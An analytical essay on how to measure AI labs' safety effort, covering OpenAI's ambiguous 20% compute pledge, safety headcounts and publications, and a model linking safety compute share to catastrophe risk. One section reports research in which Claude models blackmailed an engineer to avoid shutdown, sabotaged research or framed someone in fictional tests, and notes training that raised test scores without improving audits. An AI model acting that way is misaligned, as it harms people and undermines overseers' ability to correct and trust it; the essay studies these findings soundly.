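Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. One source told Kahn it could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year at first with most of the compute in the final year. Providing most of the compute late would have suited OpenAI's plan, since the automated researcher would need most of its chips once it existed. But that wouldn't explain why managers refused requests from people who already had experiments to run.

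OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had already replied to Leike in public, thanking him and promising to keep improving the company's safety work. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI also said it had folded the team's researchers into its wider research arm instead of keeping them isolated. That may have been better for the research, but it left no separate team whose compute anyone could compare with the pledge.

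The New Yorker later estimated, after an 18-month investigation, that the team had received only 1–2% of compute, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

The pledge's aftermath came up indirectly in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on another OpenAI safety team, testified that the company had become more focused on products, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. An OpenAI lawyer asked whether she understood that developing AI takes huge amounts of compute. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She also said the Superalignment team ended in late 2024, but Kahn's May 2024 report is better evidence of the date. The jury sided with Altman, according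 to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The case was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the company kept its pledge.

### How the promise changed

In July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honor its pledge (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that it would, NDTV reported. He added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not one particular team. Altman made the same point in an August 1 post, which LatestLY reproduced. By then, several versions of the pledge were circulating.

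| Version | 20% of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Compute secured to date | Aligning superintelligent AI | Four years |
| Senators' question, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
| Kwon's reply, summer 2024 | Computing resources OpenAI "had secured" | Safety work across the company | Several years |
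| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety work across the company | Not stated |

OpenAI was right that it had never promised all the compute to one team. But "safety work across the company" is much broader than aligning superintelligent AI. It could include misuse classifiers, monitoring and the training that teaches today's models to refuse harmful requests, most of which OpenAI would have to pay for anyway.

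The senators also made it easy for OpenAI to avoid giving a number. They asked for the actual percentage only if the company did not plan to honor the pledge, and Kwon said it did plan to.

### What 20% of a 2023 total is worth by 2027

One unit here is the compute OpenAI could use in a year with the chips it had in July 2023. If its yearly compute tripled each year, it would use 1, 3, 9 and 27 units over the four years of the pledge, or 40 in all. Safety would get 0.2 units in total if the pledge meant 5% of the 2023 amount each year, and 0.8 if it meant 20%.

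Some people took the pledge to mean a share of OpenAI's growing compute. The South China Morning Post, for example, left out the words "to date" and described the pledge as a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured "over the next four years". A fifth of each year's compute would come to 8 units.

| Year | All compute | 5% of the 2023 amount | 20% of the 2023 amount | 20% of that year's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
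| 1 | 1 | 0.05 (5%) | 0.2 (20%) | 0.2 (20%) |
| 2 | 3 | 0.05 (1.7%) | 0.2 (6.7%) | 0.6 (20%) |
| 3 | 9 | 0.05 (0.6%) | 0.2 (2.2%) | 1.8 (20%) |
| 4 | 27 | 0.05 (0.2%) | 0.2 (0.7%) | 5.4 (20%) |
| Total | 40 | 0.2 (0.5%) | 0.8 (2%) | 8 (20%) |

The percentages in brackets are shares of all the compute OpenAI uses in that year. So a pledge that sounds like a fifth of the company's compute could amount to 0.5% of it, and the most generous reading is 40 times the least generous. If "secured" included chips on order, and these tripled the starting amount, the 0.5% would become 1.5% and the 2% would become 6%.

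If the New Yorker's 1–2% refers to all of OpenAI's compute, it is at most a tenth of the 20% pledged. By these totals, though, a company that gave 1–2% of its growing compute to alignment for the full four years would provide 0.4–0.8 units, at least twice the 0.2 units that the narrowest reading requires. But the Superalignment team lasted only about ten months, and 1–2% in the first year was well below the 5% needed to spread 0.2 units evenly over four years.

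The electrical power OpenAI uses, which the company has disclosed, did roughly triple each year. Epoch AI reports that it rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. But newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, so Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips to about 1.7 million. If compute quadruples every year of the pledge, the four-year total is 85 units instead of 40, and the two narrower readings fall to about 0.2% and 0.9% of OpenAI's compute.

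Spending grew more slowly over part of this period. OpenAI's reported cloud bill was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, 2.4 times as much. Brockman testified that it would reach $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Spending and compute can grow at different rates because chip prices change, and because a bill covers a whole year while an estimate of chips in use is for a single date.

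The relationship between spending and computing power also differs between companies. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, but by Epoch AI's estimates it had about 68% as much computing power at the end of that year. Anthropic may pay less for the Amazon and Google chips it uses, or much of its growth in computing power may have come late in the year. Either way, two labs that each spent $100 million on safety compute could get quite different amounts of it.

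A fixed pledge would also have shrunk quickly as a share of Anthropic's compute spending, which is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If it had promised safety a fifth of its 2023 spending every year, that $87 million would now be about 0.2% of its annualized spending.

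### All compute, research compute or budget

A share of current compute avoids this problem, but the lab still has to choose which compute to count. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, so a fifth of all its compute that year would have been about two-fifths of its research compute.

Dividing by the whole budget gives an even smaller share. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending, based on the company's projections, lists $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for serving customers, out of $9.7 billion in total expenses. A hypothetical lab with similar accounts spends $4 billion on research compute, $3 billion on serving customers and $3 billion on everything else. Of its research compute, $200 million goes to safety. The table shows how each of four separate changes would affect its safety share if the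 price of compute stayed the same.

| Change | Share of all compute | Share of research compute | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Lab rents $3 billion more compute for customers | 2.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| Lab moves $1 billion of compute from capability research to customers | 2.9% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Lab rents $1 billion more compute, which sits idle | 2.5% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
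| Lab pays an outside firm to do half the safety work at the same cost | 1.4% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

Customer demand has the largest effect on the share in practice. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for AI-generated text is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. If a lab rents more chips to keep up, safety's share of all its compute will fall, even if its researchers have as much compute as before. If it takes the chips from capability research instead, safety's share of research compute will rise without any more safety research.

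When some chips sit idle, a safety team's share of compute depends on whether it counts what the team may use or what it does use. OpenAI promised to "dedicate" compute and later to "allocate" it. If our lab reserved its $1 billion of idle chips for safety, it could say it had allocated 15% of its compute to safety while using 2.5% for that work. Counting only the chip-hours that jobs consume would prevent this, though a lab could still inflate its share by running pointless jobs.

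The last row should worry anyone who wants labs to use independent testers. Hiring them halves the lab's safety share of research compute, because the testing now runs on somebody else's chips. Only the budget share counts what the lab pays them. Labs could also outsource capability work, for instance by buying training data that a supplier generated on its own chips, which would shrink the total and raise the safety share.

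Even the total can depend on how a company keeps its accounts. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for that compute, and Epoch AI includes it in Anthropic's total, where it makes up roughly a tenth. OpenAI didn't pay for the compute Microsoft used this way, so Epoch AI leaves it out, although including it could raise OpenAI's total by as much as about 25%. If safety took 5% of OpenAI's compute without Microsoft's, a 25% larger total would reduce that share to 4%.

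Research compute is the best of these totals for judging how a lab balances safety against capability, because sales to customers don't affect it. A lab should also report the number of chip-hours spent on safety, since the share can rise just because the lab cuts capability research. A budget share is a useful supplement because it includes salaries and outside work, but it shows little about who gets scarce chips.

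### Where the pledge failed

Choosing a better total would have fixed only part of what went wrong at OpenAI, because the pledge also lacked a unit and a schedule. Without a schedule, the company has until the four years end in July 2027, so nobody can yet prove that it has broken the narrowest version of its promise. OpenAI could have prevented this by promising, for example, a fifth of its research compute, measured in chip-hours every quarter.

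Under its later wording of the promise, OpenAI could keep it without doing any research on superintelligent AI. The narrowest reading requires 0.2 units, which is less than 1% of the compute in the fourth year of the example. OpenAI's new monitoring system, with its 20% overhead, could use that much by itself. If half of OpenAI's compute goes to research and the system covers a tenth of that, monitoring would take about 0.27 units that year.

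OpenAI's failure to report came later and would have been easy to avoid. The company already set compute budgets every quarter, so it had some record of what each team received. It could have given the senators a percentage and explained the calculation. Instead, the estimates of what the team got have come from unnamed people speaking to journalists.

The rejected requests suggest that OpenAI lacked the will to keep its pledge. A clearer definition would have made the rejections harder to excuse, but managers knew about the pledge and, by these accounts, still gave the chips to other work. OpenAI may have been so short of compute that it turned down many teams, but a team needs a guaranteed share only when compute is scarce.

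Most of Kahn's sources said the problem worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, Altman returned, and Sutskever stopped working at the company. The team had lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, in which case even Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, hadn't been able to get the team the compute the company had promised.

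## Counting safety staff and safety publications

Outsiders can observe a lab's staff more easily than its chips. Researchers sign papers, list their employers online and sometimes explain in public why they quit, so outsiders can try to count them without the lab's help. The safety share of staff is the number of people who work on safety divided by the number of all employees, or of research staff alone.

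A count of safety staff can go by job title, team or hours worked. Titles are the quickest to count, but a lab can change them overnight. A count by team misses safety researchers in product groups. Hours are the most accurate measure in principle, since one person can split a week between safety and capabilities work, but they require staff to record their time regularly.

A lab with 1,000 employees, 30 of whom do safety research, can raise its reported share of safety staff from 3% to 21% by reclassifying 180 other employees, without changing anyone's work.

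| Who counts as safety staff | Number | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 30 | 3% |
| Also 50 people who handle abusive users or work on policy | 80 | 8% |
| Also a 40-person reliability team, renamed "safety engineering" | 120 | 12% |
| Also a tenth of everyone else's time | 208 | 21% |

Every row has some merit. The people who ban abusive users prevent harm, and an engineer who builds the training system may notice a danger before a separate safety team does. But the last row is almost impossible to check, because if safety is a tenth of everyone's job, people can drop it in a busy week without leaving any record.

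Reorganizations make safety staff harder to count by team, even when nobody is trying to improve the number. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese, as vice president of research and safety. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed its safety organization under a research lead. Someone counting safety staff afterwards could include everyone who reports to Glaese or only the teams that did safety work before the merger, and the two totals might differ greatly.

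### What the companies have disclosed

The most careful attempt to get staff numbers came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, the institute asked each company roughly how many full-time technical staff worked on teams focused mainly on technical safety research. It asked them to count each person once, under their main team, and to separate work on the safety of current products from longer-term research. This definition would exclude most of the padding in the table above.

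China's Z.ai was the only company to answer the institute's survey question about safety staff with a number. It reported "10+" people, all working on the safety of current products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers, and Google DeepMind appears to have left the question blank. xAI didn't return the survey, and the institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at the company.

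Olson (2026), in the March Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gave "a rough estimate" of safety staffing. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, work full-time on safety.

| Company | Answer to the Future of Life Institute | Latest outside count |
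|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Named several teams, no numbers | Only as part of Olson's total |
| OpenAI | Named eight subteams and projects, no numbers | About 200, according to Mentat |
| Google DeepMind | Apparently blank | Only as part of Olson's total |
| Meta | Named its teams, no numbers | None |
| xAI | No survey returned | Two or three, according to Mentat |

If the figures for OpenAI and xAI are right, that leaves about 170 people for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Mentat points out that the counting method is undisclosed and that "safety" could cover alignment research, policy or the handling of abusive users. Including one borderline department of 100 people would raise the combined share from 3.4% to 4.3%. So there are no comparable figures for the five companies. Olson's total is decent evidence that full-time safety staff are a small minority, but it gives little basis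 for ranking the labs.

Even with a good count of safety staff, their share of the workforce would give a misleading trend if the rest of the company were growing quickly. According to Mentat, three days after Olson's column OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its workforce within the year. Much of the labs' recent hiring has been for selling AI. Epoch AI analyzed job advertisements and found that over a year, sales-related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. If a lab with 200 safety staff among 4,000 employees hires 2,000 salespeople, its safety share drops from 5% to 3.3%, although its safety work hasn't changed. Dividing by research staff would avoid this, but it would require deciding who counts as a researcher, such as whether to include an engineer who helps a bank install Claude.

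### What publications can stand in for

Since the companies won't give staff numbers, their published research is the obvious substitute. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, published in January 2026 and cross-posted to LessWrong, covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023.

The author wrote a program to collect the titles and dates, then used a language model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no and fitted a separate curve for each company to show how the chance that a new publication was about safety had changed over time.

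The curve rose for OpenAI, rose slightly for Google DeepMind, and clearly fell for Anthropic. The fall surprised the author, who had expected Anthropic to rank first. The author concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from 2023, and that someone judging only by today's output might rank it level with OpenAI.

That conclusion is less certain than it sounds. A commenter pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which the program seems to have missed. If safety researchers moved their work there while the main site filled up with other announcements, the curve would fall even if the research hadn't changed. The author similarly suggests that the people behind products such as Claude Code have simply become more vocal.

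The author also warns against comparing Google DeepMind with the other two. Adding a paper to an index is a much lower bar than putting a post on the company's front page, and Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its main models. The author thinks Google DeepMind's figure is probably the closest of the three to how researchers actually divide their time.

Some of the weaknesses are arithmetical. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years come to about six a year, so reclassifying a single post would move a year's share by 17 percentage points. The method also rounds each post's probability of being about safety, so if ten posts each had a 40% chance, it would count none, although we would expect about four to be about safety. A short note by one person also counts as much as a year's work by thirty. The author suggests using preprints (papers released before formal publication) instead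 of blog posts, which would at least make the units more alike.

The largest bias, which better data wouldn't remove, is that labs keep most of their work on frontier models secret. Suppose a lab produces 10 safety papers and 30 capability papers in a year. If it publishes them all, safety papers make up 25% of its publications. If it withholds 20 of the capability papers because they would help competitors, the safety share rises to 50%. The share can therefore reflect how much capability research a lab withholds as much as how much safety research it does. It is most useful for tracking one company while its publishing habits stay the same, but Anthropic's appear to have changed.

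### Who leaves and who stays

Companies can hold back safety research too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at the company on publishing research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work. He said that of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there, about 16 were left. He thought they were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned toward products. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest AI systems.

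This is one former employee's estimate, though the article names ten people who had left, including both leaders of the Superalignment team and OpenAI cofounder John Schulman. If OpenAI had replaced each person who left with a new graduate, its safety headcount would have returned to 30, and an outsider relying on that number would have seen no change.

The fall from 30 to 16 could also exaggerate the loss. Kokotajlo said that some of the remaining researchers had moved to other teams where they could do similar work, and his count left out OpenAI staff who worked on the safety of current models. Schulman went to Anthropic, so his departure wasn't a loss to the field.

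OpenAI's safety staff likely grew between August 2024, when Kokotajlo counted 16 people, and March 2026, when the figure was about 200, but the twelvefold difference is not a reliable measure of that growth. Kokotajlo counted people working on the dangers of future, much more powerful systems, while the later figure probably includes many who work on today's products.

Departures have continued since. Johannes Heidecke replaced Lilian Weng as OpenAI's head of safety systems in 2024. He was leaving by July 2026, and Stan reports that Saachi Jain took over on an interim basis. Three people held the job in about two years, but a headcount would have shown one person throughout. OpenAI still named Heidecke as one of two safety leaders in its answer to the Future of Life Institute, which published the answer in the month his departure became public.

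In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about global risks. Within about a week, OpenAI was reported to have disbanded its Mission Alignment team, according to the newsletter Memorandum. In September, another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned over the possibility that AI could cause human extinction, and his post announcing it went viral (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*).

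Public resignations are a poor measure of turnover, because most people leave quietly and those who don't are often the most worried. A retention rate would be better. Fortune (2025) reported figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire, which put retention among employees hired over the previous two years at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for Google DeepMind and 67% for OpenAI. But these figures cover employees in all roles. No lab publishes a separate rate for safety staff, which could be compared with the rate for capability researchers to show whether safety staff are leaving faster.

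### What payroll records changed in nursing homes

US nursing homes used to report their own staffing levels. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main public health insurance programs, now collects the data from payroll and other records that it can audit. It began publishing the results in spring 2018, according to *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019).

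Each nursing home must submit the hours every employee worked each day, the type of job, and whether the person was on salary or on contract. *Staffing Patterns in US Nursing Homes During COVID-19 Outbreaks* explains that each employee also has a unique identifier, which lets researchers follow people over time. The study used records for an average of 3.6 million staff members a year.

Williams and colleagues examined about 15,650 nursing homes and found an average of 3.85 hours of staff time per resident per day. Staffing was about 17% lower on weekends than on weekdays, and registered nurse staffing was 38% lower. A home could have reported an honest average and still left families unaware of how few nurses were there on a Sunday, so the gap doesn't prove that homes had exaggerated in their earlier reports. Daily records also let researchers study whether unstable staffing goes with worse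 care, which is the subject of *Association of Staffing Instability With Quality of Nursing Home Care*.

Similar records would expose several ways a lab could make its staffing figures misleading. An auditor with employee identifiers would see if 40 people had moved from a reliability team to "safety engineering" on the same day, or if a team of 30 had replaced half its members in a year. The nursing home data include contractors, so a lab that followed the same rules would have to count them in its total.

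Payroll records can't establish who counts as safety staff, though. A nursing home can't turn a cook into a registered nurse by changing a job title, because nurses need a license, but a lab can turn any engineer into a safety engineer that way. Payroll records also wouldn't help with a company that credits a tenth of everyone's time to safety, because they don't show what people worked on.

CMS's denominator may be the more useful part to copy. CMS divides a nursing home's staff hours by its number of residents, which CMS calculates from separate health assessments, so hiring an accountant doesn't lower the home's figure. The number of residents also partly indicates how much care the home needs to provide. Similarly, a lab could report its safety staff per unit of research compute. If its research compute quadrupled in a year while its safety staff doubled, each safety researcher would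 have twice as much AI research to keep up with, even if safety staff had become a larger share of the lab's employees.

### When AI does the research

All of these counts assume that people do the work. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the company's estimate for August 2026, and an employee count does not include that 26%.

Suppose Claude leads 26 of every 100 research tasks and people lead the other 74, a tenth of which are safety research, in line with a staff share of 10%. With that staff share, safety could make up anywhere from 7.4% of all tasks, if none of Claude's concern safety, to 33.4%, if all of them do.

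The true figure is more likely to be near the low end, because AI probably speeds up capability research more than safety research. The best evidence on the speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal records, including staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, and that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed.

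Much of that evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. An AI agent can try a hundred ways to make training faster and keep whichever scores best, but there is no such score for whether a model would deceive its makers in a situation nobody has tested. In a lab with 50 safety researchers and 450 capability researchers, safety has 10% of the research staff. If AI doubles the capability researchers' output but raises the safety researchers' output by only a fifth, the lab has the equivalent of 900 people on capability and 60 on safety, and safety's share of the work falls to about 6% with no change in staff.

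Safety research won't necessarily stay behind. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has a group working on automating alignment, and AI is getting better at the less mechanical parts of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

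If safety work becomes easier to automate, headcount will instead understate how much of it a lab does. A lab that used ten people and several thousand AI agents for testing that once took a hundred people would report a much smaller safety staff, even though it might be doing far more testing. The share of compute used for safety can at least reflect this change, because the agents run on chips.

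## Whether a larger share buys more safety

A compute share can reflect the work of AI agents, but it matters to outsiders only if using more compute for safety makes a lab's AI safer. That happens only when a shortage of chips is holding back safety work, the extra chips go to work that reduces danger, and the lab applies the results to the models it trains and releases.

### When more chips help

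Safety researchers have sometimes lacked compute, as OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly did. But compute wasn't the main constraint for the more than 400 AI researchers surveyed by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, and more of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success. The survey is older and covered AI research in general, so it is weak evidence about safety teams at leading labs.

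Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) offer more direct evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They write that human researchers' time still limits progress even on failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception or obeying a disguised harmful request. A researcher must propose a fix, run the experiment, and check that the fix works in new situations without damaging the model's other abilities.

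They had AI agents run this cycle. Five agents worked in parallel on each of ten failures for up to 48 hours, and each proposed fix got about 30 minutes of training on one H200 chip. The best fixes reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen. On average, the agents took six hours to beat the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

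So compute can now replace some of the scarce researcher time, but this project needed very little compute. The agents proposed about 1,660 fixes, which comes to roughly 830 chip-hours of training. OpenAI could do that much training in about two seconds with all the chips Epoch AI estimates it had at the end of 2025. Even counting the compute needed to run the agents and score their work, a project like this would barely change a large lab's safety share.

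Agents also need a score they can try to raise. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude worked on getting a strong model to learn well from a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The score was how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do was closed. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days. The agents had closed 97% after five more days, for about $18,000.

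But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company had picked a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. Anthropic suggests that the bottleneck could move from having ideas to evaluating them. A lab in that position could double its safety compute and mostly get more results that nobody has time to check. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper, disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up as AI becomes more capable, and points to structural barriers.

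### How much the choice of work matters

Two safety projects can use similar amounts of compute and achieve very different results. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude 4 models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where they sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

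The first remedy, training the model on examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, worked poorly until the examples also explained why the AI refused to do wrong. The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are short pieces of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehavior in the tests |
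|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behavior in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More dilemmas with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training compute for a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so training on the advice took about a tenth as much compute as training on the plain examples of good behavior. It also reduced misbehavior three times as much. That reduction depended on a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

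Some of the training may even have done harm by leaving the lab less able to detect a problem it hasn't solved. Training on situations like the tests improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. All the compute used for this training would count toward a safety share.

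In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In related experiments, the gains from the constitution documents lasted through later training. The researchers don't fully understand why these methods work, and they tested them mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. A near-zero rate on three tests also doesn't rule out misbehavior in untested situations.

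More safety compute could still help. The token counts leave out the compute used to write the examples and to test the versions that failed, and the researchers say that trying many versions was one of the most important parts of the work. A team with more chips can try more versions. But an outsider who sees only the total can't tell whether a lab is still using the 15% method or has found the 1% one.

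The lab then has to use what it finds. Anthropic applied these methods to every production model from Opus 4.5 onward, so this research reached customers. A lab can also use a finding by delaying a release, which, like OpenAI's pause in training, need not change the safety share. Gan notes that Anthropic told investors in its registration statement that it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep pace.

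### A model of what the share buys

Gan's paper on compute allocation contains a mathematical model of how the share of compute devoted to safety could affect the risk of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a lab going at full speed gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and gets through this period in 18 months.

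The hazard at any moment is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has happened yet. One part, the state hazard, comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and its risk accumulates every month. The other part, the step hazard, comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long that takes.

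Safety research reduces both by building up a stock of knowledge:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−knowledge)

Knowledge bought early is worth more, because it reduces the hazard in every later month. At a safety share of 5%, a year of research adds about 1.03 units of knowledge, which cuts later hazard to e^(−1.03), or 36% of what it would otherwise be. For other shares, the speed of learning is:

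learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

The first half is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a lab learns by studying the models its customers use. Because of the square root, each additional point of compute adds less than the one before.

| Safety share | Learning speed | Later hazard after a year of learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 60% |
| 1% | 0.72 | 47% |
| 5% | 1.00 | 36% |
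| 10% | 1.21 | 29% |
| 25% | 1.62 | 19% |

The model adds up the hazard over the whole takeoff period to get a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75%.

If a lab takes extra safety compute from customers, they get less service, but new capabilities arrive on the same dates. If it takes the compute from capability research, progress slows. Halving the research share from 50% to 25%, for example, extends the takeoff period from 18 months to 22. This gives knowledge more time to build up before each more dangerous level, but it also leaves the lab exposed for more months at each level. On balance, in Gan's main comparison, adding a percentage point to the safety share cuts the hazard by 25% more when the compute comes from research than when it comes from customers.

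But customers also lose when research slows, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that the lab will no longer need for research once the takeoff period ends. Taking the safety compute from customers now does less harm than taking it from research if customers could use all those chips at once, and more harm if they couldn't. The better source also depends on how large the research share already is. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes that a lab like that should slow capability research, although the 73% includes free users.

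In the main calculation, the lab may reduce the value customers get during the takeoff period by 11.5%. With a constant split, this allows a safety share of about 15% and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. If the lab instead starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and gradually lowers the share to 5%, the probability falls to 51% for the same loss to customers.

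### Where the numbers come from

The 75% and the 51% rest on judgments and assumptions and are not estimates of the real risk. The 75% is a judgment from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the paper that introduced this model, Gan set the productivity of safety research to match another of the project's judgments, which Gan interprets as a 12-month pause cutting the probability to 40%. Gan writes that nobody has measured how productive safety research is at reducing hazard. The 5% starting share and the square root are also assumptions.

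Whether a larger share produces more safety depends heavily on how productive safety research is. Gan tested raising the safety share from 5% to 14.5%, with the increase taken from the share used to serve customers, under different assumptions about how safety research works.

| Assumption | Probability at 5% | Probability at 14.5% | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 75.0% | 58.1% | 17 |
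| Safety research a quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 1 |
| Safety research half as productive | 93.5% | 88.4% | 5 |
| Safety research 1.5 times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 20 |
| Learning also grows with the amount of compute | 59.2% | 35.2% | 24 |
| Safety research also advances capability | 75.0% | 58.7% | 16 |

Almost tripling the safety share could therefore do a great deal of good or make almost no difference. The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If the danger continued at full strength, the risk would stay above 99% at either share. A lower starting risk changes the result less. If full speed carries a 25% risk, the plan that starts with a high safety share lowers it to about 14%.

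In the last row of the table, five chips doing safety research advance capability as much as one chip doing capability research. Raising the safety share by 9.5 points therefore advances capability as much as raising the research share by 1.9 points. The lab reaches dangerous levels of capability slightly sooner and with slightly less knowledge, so the extra safety compute achieves a little less.

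The effect on costs is larger. Because the takeoff period ends sooner, customers lose less. A regulator who knew this could have paid for enough additional safety research to cut the probability by another 5 points. So dual-use work isn't necessarily a bad use of safety compute, at least when the overlap is this small. But if safety research is also unproductive and its lessons only partly carry over to stronger models, the larger share lowers the probability from 98.6% to 98.1%.

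### Equal shares, unequal risks

Even if every assumption in the main version of the model were right, the safety share alone wouldn't determine the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the model to three competing labs. In each case below, every lab gives 5% of its compute to safety, but the labs devote different amounts to capability research. The third column is calculated from the first two.

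| Capability research | Safety share of all compute | Safety share of research compute | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 9% | 18 months | 75% |
| 7.7% | 5% | 39% | 30 months | 47% |
| 0.06% | 5% | 99% | 69 months | 6% |

The slower labs are safer because they have more time to learn before their models become dangerous. This effect is reflected in safety's share of research compute but not in its share of all compute. A lab that raises safety's share of research compute only by cutting capability research does no more safety research per month, but in this model it is still much safer.

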